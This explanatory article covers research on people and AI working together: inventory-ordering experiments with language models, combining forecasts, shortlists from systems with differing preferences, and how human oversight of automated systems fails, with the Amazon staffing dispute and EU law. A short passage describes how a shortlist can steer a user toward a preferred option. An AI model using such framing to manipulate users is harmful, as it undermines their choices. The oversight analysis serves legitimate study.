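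| Method, without people | All 1,320 cases | The 440 with lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| OR rule | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| OR rule with the language model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Language model advised by the OR rule | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The language model here is Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three tested. In one case, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in transit. The model identified several shipments as lost, leaving only 390 units still coming, and ordered 210 more. It could also mistake chance variation for a trend. When demand that averaged about 100 reached 145 in one period, the model treated the increase as lasting. The rule alone did best when demand was steady and deliveries were reliable.

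The 69 people in the classroom experiment were each to play three games based on real fashion products, one with each kind of help. The researchers also ran the automatic methods on the same games.

| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| OR rule | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the OR rule | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the OR rule | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
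| Person who saw the advice of both the rule and the language model | 0.534 |

When Baek and colleagues compared the arrangements game by game, the last one beat the better of its two main competitors by about 0.05, or 10 percent. People changed the model's orders most where they noticed something it had missed or given too little weight. They reacted to sudden changes in demand for swimwear. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. A quarter of orders for a pair of trousers never arrived, and people ordered more than the model, which did not always detect the losses.

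People who could only give guidance noticed the same things. One told the model that "some orders may never arrive". This suggests that they scored lower because the language model was poor at turning such remarks into orders, and a stronger model might do better.

### How many people gained

Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so individual gains are not directly visible. Baek and colleagues instead derive a minimum share of people who must have gained. Let $a$ be the better of a person's own score and the model's average score, and $b$ the person's score with the model's help. Suppose 80 percent of people have an $a$ of at most 0.5, but only 30 percent have a $b$ of at most 0.5. Then 70 percent score above 0.5 with help, and at most 20 percent could have had an $a$ above it. At least 50 percent must have gained. With $F_a$ and $F_b$ for the shares at or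 below a threshold $t$, the general form is

$$P(b>a)\;\ge\;\max_t\,\bigl[F_a(t)-F_b(t)\bigr].$$

| Game | Minimum share who gained | 95% interval | Average individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% | 36 to 81% | 0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | 12 to 58% | −0.012, uncertain |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 16 to 66% | 0.022, uncertain |

The minimum share of people who gained does not show whether others lost. In the blazer game, the average change was slightly negative, so if 30 percent gained, others probably lost.

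Luck can also inflate the bound. The language model's score varied from run to run, but $a$ uses its average, so someone who copied every recommendation would beat that average about half the time. If everyone did worse alone than the model and everyone copied it, $F_a$ at the model's average would be 100 percent and $F_b$ about 50 percent. By the formula, half the people would then have gained, although none had contributed anything. With only about 20 people per game and type of help, the largest gap between two distributions also tends to be too high. Copying can't explain the overall gain, though, because copiers would on average score the same as the model. The evidence that people added something is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many did.

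The players were student volunteers in a classroom, and three games are little evidence about ordering in general. The trousers game included lost orders, which the OR rule could not detect. The language models were small and fast. Seeing the rule's advice barely changed the score of the weakest model, GPT-5 Mini, on the 1,320 cases (0.461 compared with 0.460).

Everyone in the experiment had the OR rule, including people in the "human alone" baseline. The rule may have raised their scores, which would make complementarity harder to show, or it may have misled them by counting lost orders. The experiment therefore shows only what a language model adds for someone who already has a rule.

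### Better rules and stronger models

A person added 0.090 to the OR rule's score but only 0.052 to that of the language model, the better machine. Later results on the 1,320 cases suggest that the person's contribution could shrink further, though none of those results involved people.

In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave the rule's advice to Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger language model, which scored 0.560 on 60 randomly chosen cases. Their own program, which uses no language model while it runs, scored 0.598 on the same cases and 0.625 on all 1,320. The system in *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.631 at the retailer JD.com. It used a language model only during design, partly to guess from product descriptions when each item would sell. Without the parts the language model had designed, it still scored 0.618.

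The OR rule in the original study was a weak baseline. When Vatsa and Eiers gave it better estimates of demand and deliveries, its score rose from 0.445 to 0.531, almost as high as the score with the language model in charge. Liu and colleagues' program uses stock records to detect a lost order one period later, so a student who noticed lost orders would have little to add. Both teams knew the benchmark while developing their programs, which may have inflated their scores, but the improvement over the old rule is large.

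Stronger language models don't always beat simple rules. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of 20 vending sites over 180 days, four of five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based program. People can also contribute where an AI fails. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people with AI help did better than they did alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The models in that study, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are old, and people added more to the weaker one, which narrowed the large gap between the two. People probably do contribute less as models improve, at least where people and models see the same data, but testing this directly would require repeating the classroom experiment with a strong model and a good rule.

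### When a weaker judge can still help

A less accurate planner can improve on a program if the two make different errors. Suppose both forecast demand without a consistent bias. The planner's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$, the program's $\sigma_A$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. If the planner's forecast gets weight $w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_A^2+w^2\sigma_P^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_P.$$

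For a small $w$, this variance is lower than the program's own only if $\rho<\sigma_A/\sigma_P$. Otherwise, giving the planner more weight doesn't help either. The table is for a planner who is typically off by 20 crates.

| Program's typical error | Planner helps if the correlation is below | Best mix, unrelated errors | Half of each, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
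| 10 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.9 | 10.3 |

As the program improves, the planner's errors must be more independent of the program's for the planner's input to help, and the possible gain becomes small. Averaging the two estimates, as people often do with advice, then makes the result worse than using the program's alone.

Finding the best mix also requires knowing how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who knows only that an AI's forecasts are related to the truth to some minimum degree. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, or tend to go in the opposite direction, using the AI cautiously is certain to improve the person's forecasts on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, this guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder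 found that the errors of people and language models tended to go in the same direction. Telling the model to focus on what others might have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

One reason people and algorithms make different errors is that people can have private information, such as a manager's knowledge of a street festival. In the classroom experiment, people and the language model had much the same information, so people contributed by interpreting it differently. Merchants who talk to suppliers could add more, even to a very good program.

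When people and an AI make different mistakes, combining their answers helps only if someone can tell which of them is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception. The AI answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the majority of the people asked were right on 49.9 percent. On 8.9 percent of questions the AI was wrong and people were right, so always picking the correct side would have raised the score to about 78 percent. Picking the side that stated higher confidence raised it only to 69.3 percent, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

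Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People had mostly learned to accept good suggestions, which adds nothing to what the AI could do alone.

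Dividing a task between a person and an algorithm can avoid the need for someone to choose between their answers. A merchant can forecast demand while an algorithm calculates how much to stock, and neither has to judge the other's whole answer. Xu and colleagues tried something similar by splitting questions into parts and sending people the parts where the AI was unsure. In small samples, this helped with searching for facts and reading long documents, but not with spotting deception, where the evidence may lie in the conversation as a whole.

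### A shortlist from a system with other preferences

In all these experiments, the person and the algorithm have the same goal. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that ranks options differently from its user. The system picks a shortlist and the user chooses from it, sometimes mistaking a worse option for the best.

In one example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but has a 10 percent chance of confusing the first two. Alone, she takes route 1 in 90 percent of cases. A map program ranks route 3 higher than she would and shows her only routes 1 and 3. With the program, she always takes route 1, because she can no longer confuse it with route 2.

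Song and colleagues prove a more general result by swapping two options in the system's ranking, so that the one the user likes less moves up. The swap helps if both are among the options the user values least, but hurts if it moves the user's favourite down. When only the favourite has any value, the best system puts it first and lists the rest in the reverse of the user's order, so the favourite tends to appear beside something easy to reject.

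This method works only if the system can identify the person's favourite. Suppose the map program sometimes mistakes route 2 for Alice's favourite, route 1. If it shows its first choice beside route 3, she can take route 1 only when the program is right. If it shows routes 1 and 2, she takes route 1 in 90 percent of cases, whether or not the program is right. The easy comparison is therefore better only if the program identifies her favourite more than 90 percent of the time, which is more often than she does herself when choosing between routes 1 and 2. A transport office could also exploit this method by showing a superintendent the timetable it prefers beside an obviously bad one.

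Song and colleagues use "uplift" to mean that every type of user does better with a shared system than they would alone. This is a weaker standard than complementarity because it doesn't involve a comparison with the algorithm alone, whose performance has no clear meaning when people disagree about what is best. A system that maximizes total benefit can fail to provide uplift. If 99 percent of users want one thing and 1 percent want another, its shortlist will suit the 99 percent and may leave the others worse off than with no system.

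Adding a little randomness to the list sometimes helps, because the minority gains a lot when its favourite occasionally appears, while most other users ignore it. This depends on each person choosing separately, but a school district has to choose one timetable for everyone.

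## Human oversight in name and in fact

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and can intervene. Even when that person adds nothing to an algorithm's results, a company may keep them in charge because the law requires it or because someone has to answer for the decisions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight works only if the person can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions, and intends to do the job properly. In a planning office, an employer can check whether the planner knows enough to recognize a bad plan, has time to look at it, has the authority to reject it, and won't suffer for doing so.

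From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were supposed to review the debt notices that a program called Robodebt sent to welfare recipients. They could stop a notice, but their targets rewarded issuing more notices, and many staff passed them on without a proper review.

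Even a sensible rule can discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may not override if they think they couldn't explain their decision well. A company that wants reasons for overrides can reduce this problem by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

### A veto with 15 seconds to use it

Suppose a planner needs three minutes to check a recommendation properly, and 5 percent of recommendations are wrong. The planner checks a random sample, notices every error in it, and spends no extra time on corrections.

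| Recommendations per hour | Seconds for each | Share the planner can check | Errors per hour | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 33% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 240 | 15 | 8% | 12 | 1 | 11 |

The planner catches one error an hour regardless of workload. At 240 recommendations an hour, the company's records list 240 human approvals, but the planner checks only 20 of the recommendations. Checking all 240 would take 12 planners, which might cost more than the software saves.

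A filter that flags suspicious recommendations can help. If it flags 20 an hour and eight of the 12 errors are among them, four get through. But the filter may use the same faulty data as the recommendations. If the stock count is wrong, an order based on it may look normal, so the planner should also check a few recommendations that the filter didn't flag.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends limiting the workload for each shift and assigning no other duties during oversight. In this example, the right maximum is 20 recommendations an hour.

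### Harder cases and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of the rest. Operators must also take over when the system fails, often in unusual conditions, but they no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. Operators of more reliable systems are therefore less prepared to take over.

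Bainbridge also concluded, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A planner overseeing an optimizer can check that a nursing roster covers every shift, but can't confirm by hand that it is the cheapest of millions of possible rosters. Judging whether the roster will work on a particular ward on a Sunday night takes experience, which the planner may lose after years of approving rosters instead of writing them.

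*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much practice an organization will pay for when an automated checker works alongside its staff. Additional human skill usually prevents fewer errors when the checker is better, so an organization that minimizes its expected costs maintains less skill. In the paper's numerical example, the organization with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 percent for the organization with the weakest. When the checker first fails, staff who worked with the best one catch 21.5 percent of errors, while staff who worked with the weakest catch 75.0 percent.

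In this model, the organization lets skills fade because that is its cheapest policy on average, not because it is careless. With the best checker, ensuring that staff catch at least half of all errors during any failure raises costs about 15 percent above the minimum. The organization can also have staff flag more cases. Accepting false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without new training.

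Retraining after a failure takes time. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To keep at least one unit of skill throughout, the organization must start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3}\approx 1.37,$$

because its existing skill has to last through three periods of loss. Nor do skills return by themselves when an organization removes the software, as *AI Debris* (2026) points out.

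The figures in the model are invented, and the evidence on real skill loss comes mostly from outside planning. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. After AI became routine, they found a potentially precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this result: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and two other measures of detection did not significantly decline.

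In aviation, which has a longer record with automation, pilots who rely on it keep most of their manual control skills but lose more of their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Those two skills are closer to a planner's work. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. Planners with long experience may therefore still lose skill if they stop planning themselves.

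Recruiters are closer to planners, because many now use AI to help evaluate applicants. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters, especially junior ones, seemed afraid or unable to do parts of the job themselves. The junior recruiters may never have learned these parts, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that this could happen to anyone who starts a career with AI agents.

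Some industries require practice. To keep an active licence, reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Once a week, a planning department could have each planner draw up a plan before seeing the solver's. This would keep planners in practice and show the department how their plans compare with the solver's.

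A company may be reluctant to pay for such practice because planners can take their skills to a competitor. But *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) shows that competition for staff can make companies invest more when workers choose employers partly for the skills they will learn.

### Amazon's warehouse managers

In July 2026, Business Insider used internal documents and chat messages to report on a conflict over staffing software in Amazon's warehouses. One program, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon calls those figures inaccurate and hypothetical, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*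 (2026).

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the report, describes managers who ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to turn the automation off. When Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes. According to the documents, some warehouses had too many staff and hid working hours by editing time records. One planning document read, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

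The managers said that the software lacked facts they could see on the warehouse floor. It overreacted to brief drops in package volume and took people away from urgent work. One manager asked whether the software knew that a tall, strong worker was better at catching up on a backlog than a small 67-year-old.

Amazon said the report's premise was wrong. It said that it was testing the software at a few US warehouses, that managers kept the final decision, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It also said that the chat channel included only a few managers and existed to collect criticism of the pilot.

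Overrides like these can be selfish or well informed. A manager who keeps five extra people to protect one area's productivity hurts the rest of the warehouse. But a manager is right to refuse a move if work stops in one area for six minutes and the nearest busy area is a five-minute walk away. A worker who goes there and starts back when work resumes does one minute of useful work and then misses five minutes at the original post.

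Another argument in the documents was that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly true, since a company can't see the results of recommendations that nobody follows, but enforcing all of them would hide what the managers would have achieved otherwise. Amazon could instead enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, much as the car-parts retailer and Zalando did with overrides.

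One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was a fall in the number of manual changes, which could happen because the recommendations improved or because managers gave up. A manager who knows that the company counts overrides as failures has a reason to avoid them even when they are justified. And if the software decides who works where, Amazon can't fairly hold managers responsible for delays that the software's staffing decisions cause.

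### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how people keep that competence when AI does the routine work. Neither article sets a minimum time for checking an output.

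The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that evaluates their performance. A program that sends the fastest packers to the busiest area would probably count, but one that only calculates how many people each area needs probably would not. A conventional solver with a hand-written formula may not even meet the Act's definition of AI. A staffing program could therefore become a high-risk system in Europe if it took into account the individual strengths that Amazon's manager missed.

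These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. It applies to automated decision systems in general, so a platform can't avoid it by using a conventional solver. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The directive requires platforms to employ enough competent overseers and to protect them from dismissal or discipline for overriding the system. Unlike Article 14, this protection addresses the fourth condition directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too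 early to tell how well these rules work.

### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

In a 2022 article examining 41 policies on government algorithms, the researcher Ben Green argued that requiring a human overseer can do harm. According to Green, these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the overseer as a safeguard, and avoid responsibility for any harm it causes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green as writing that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

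Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system as safe because it has a "human in the loop". They think "in the loop" confuses two meanings. In engineering, a person in a control loop receives information and sends back instructions that change what the machine does. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is only kept informed, like a manager who receives a copy of every roster.

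European law gives organizations a reason to add human oversight in name only. Some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organization might add a person who approves everything and claim that the protections no longer apply. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organizations should presume that the system is making the decisions.

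An overseer with real authority may still not correct an unfair system. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests first.

Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the debate centres on the person who operates the system, when the more important question is whether the people subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that determine the course of a life. One week's shifts at a coffee shop don't do that, but Jannette Navarro, the Starbucks barista, put her degree on hold because her shifts were so unpredictable. A conscientious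 manager could have approved each of her schedules, because the harm came from late notice week after week. Navarro needed a way to challenge the scheduling rules, which a manager's veto over individual schedules did not give her.

Supporters of oversight can answer that people do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite such cases and describe the research as mixed. The car-parts buyers, for example, raised profits when they overrode the program on new products. Dropping the requirement for an overseer would also leave a flawed algorithm in use with even less to stop it. But none of this justifies assuming a particular overseer is effective. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

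### Testing whether oversight works

A low override rate can mean the software is excellent, or that planners are approving output they have no time to read. The EDPS checklist recommends planting errors where they can't harm anyone and measuring how quickly and accurately operators respond.

Suppose a company plants 40 errors among a month's recommendations. If the planner approves one, the company removes it before it takes effect. The planner catches ten of the 40, or 25 percent, and also catches five real errors. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were about 5/0.25 = 20 real errors that month, and about 15 got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, the planner's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent.

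Planted errors resemble mistakes somebody has already thought of, so a planner may do worse on new ones. The EDPS therefore also recommends auditing a sample of past decisions, testing operators without the software, and letting the people affected appeal. An outside auditor is useful because a company that has advertised its human oversight has little reason to look for failures. One test before launch isn't enough, since workloads grow and skills fade, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment.

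If planners miss three quarters of the planted errors, the company can give them more time and training, or limit the software to decisions where mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse. The company shouldn't use planners' approval to justify software that would otherwise be unacceptable. The EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.
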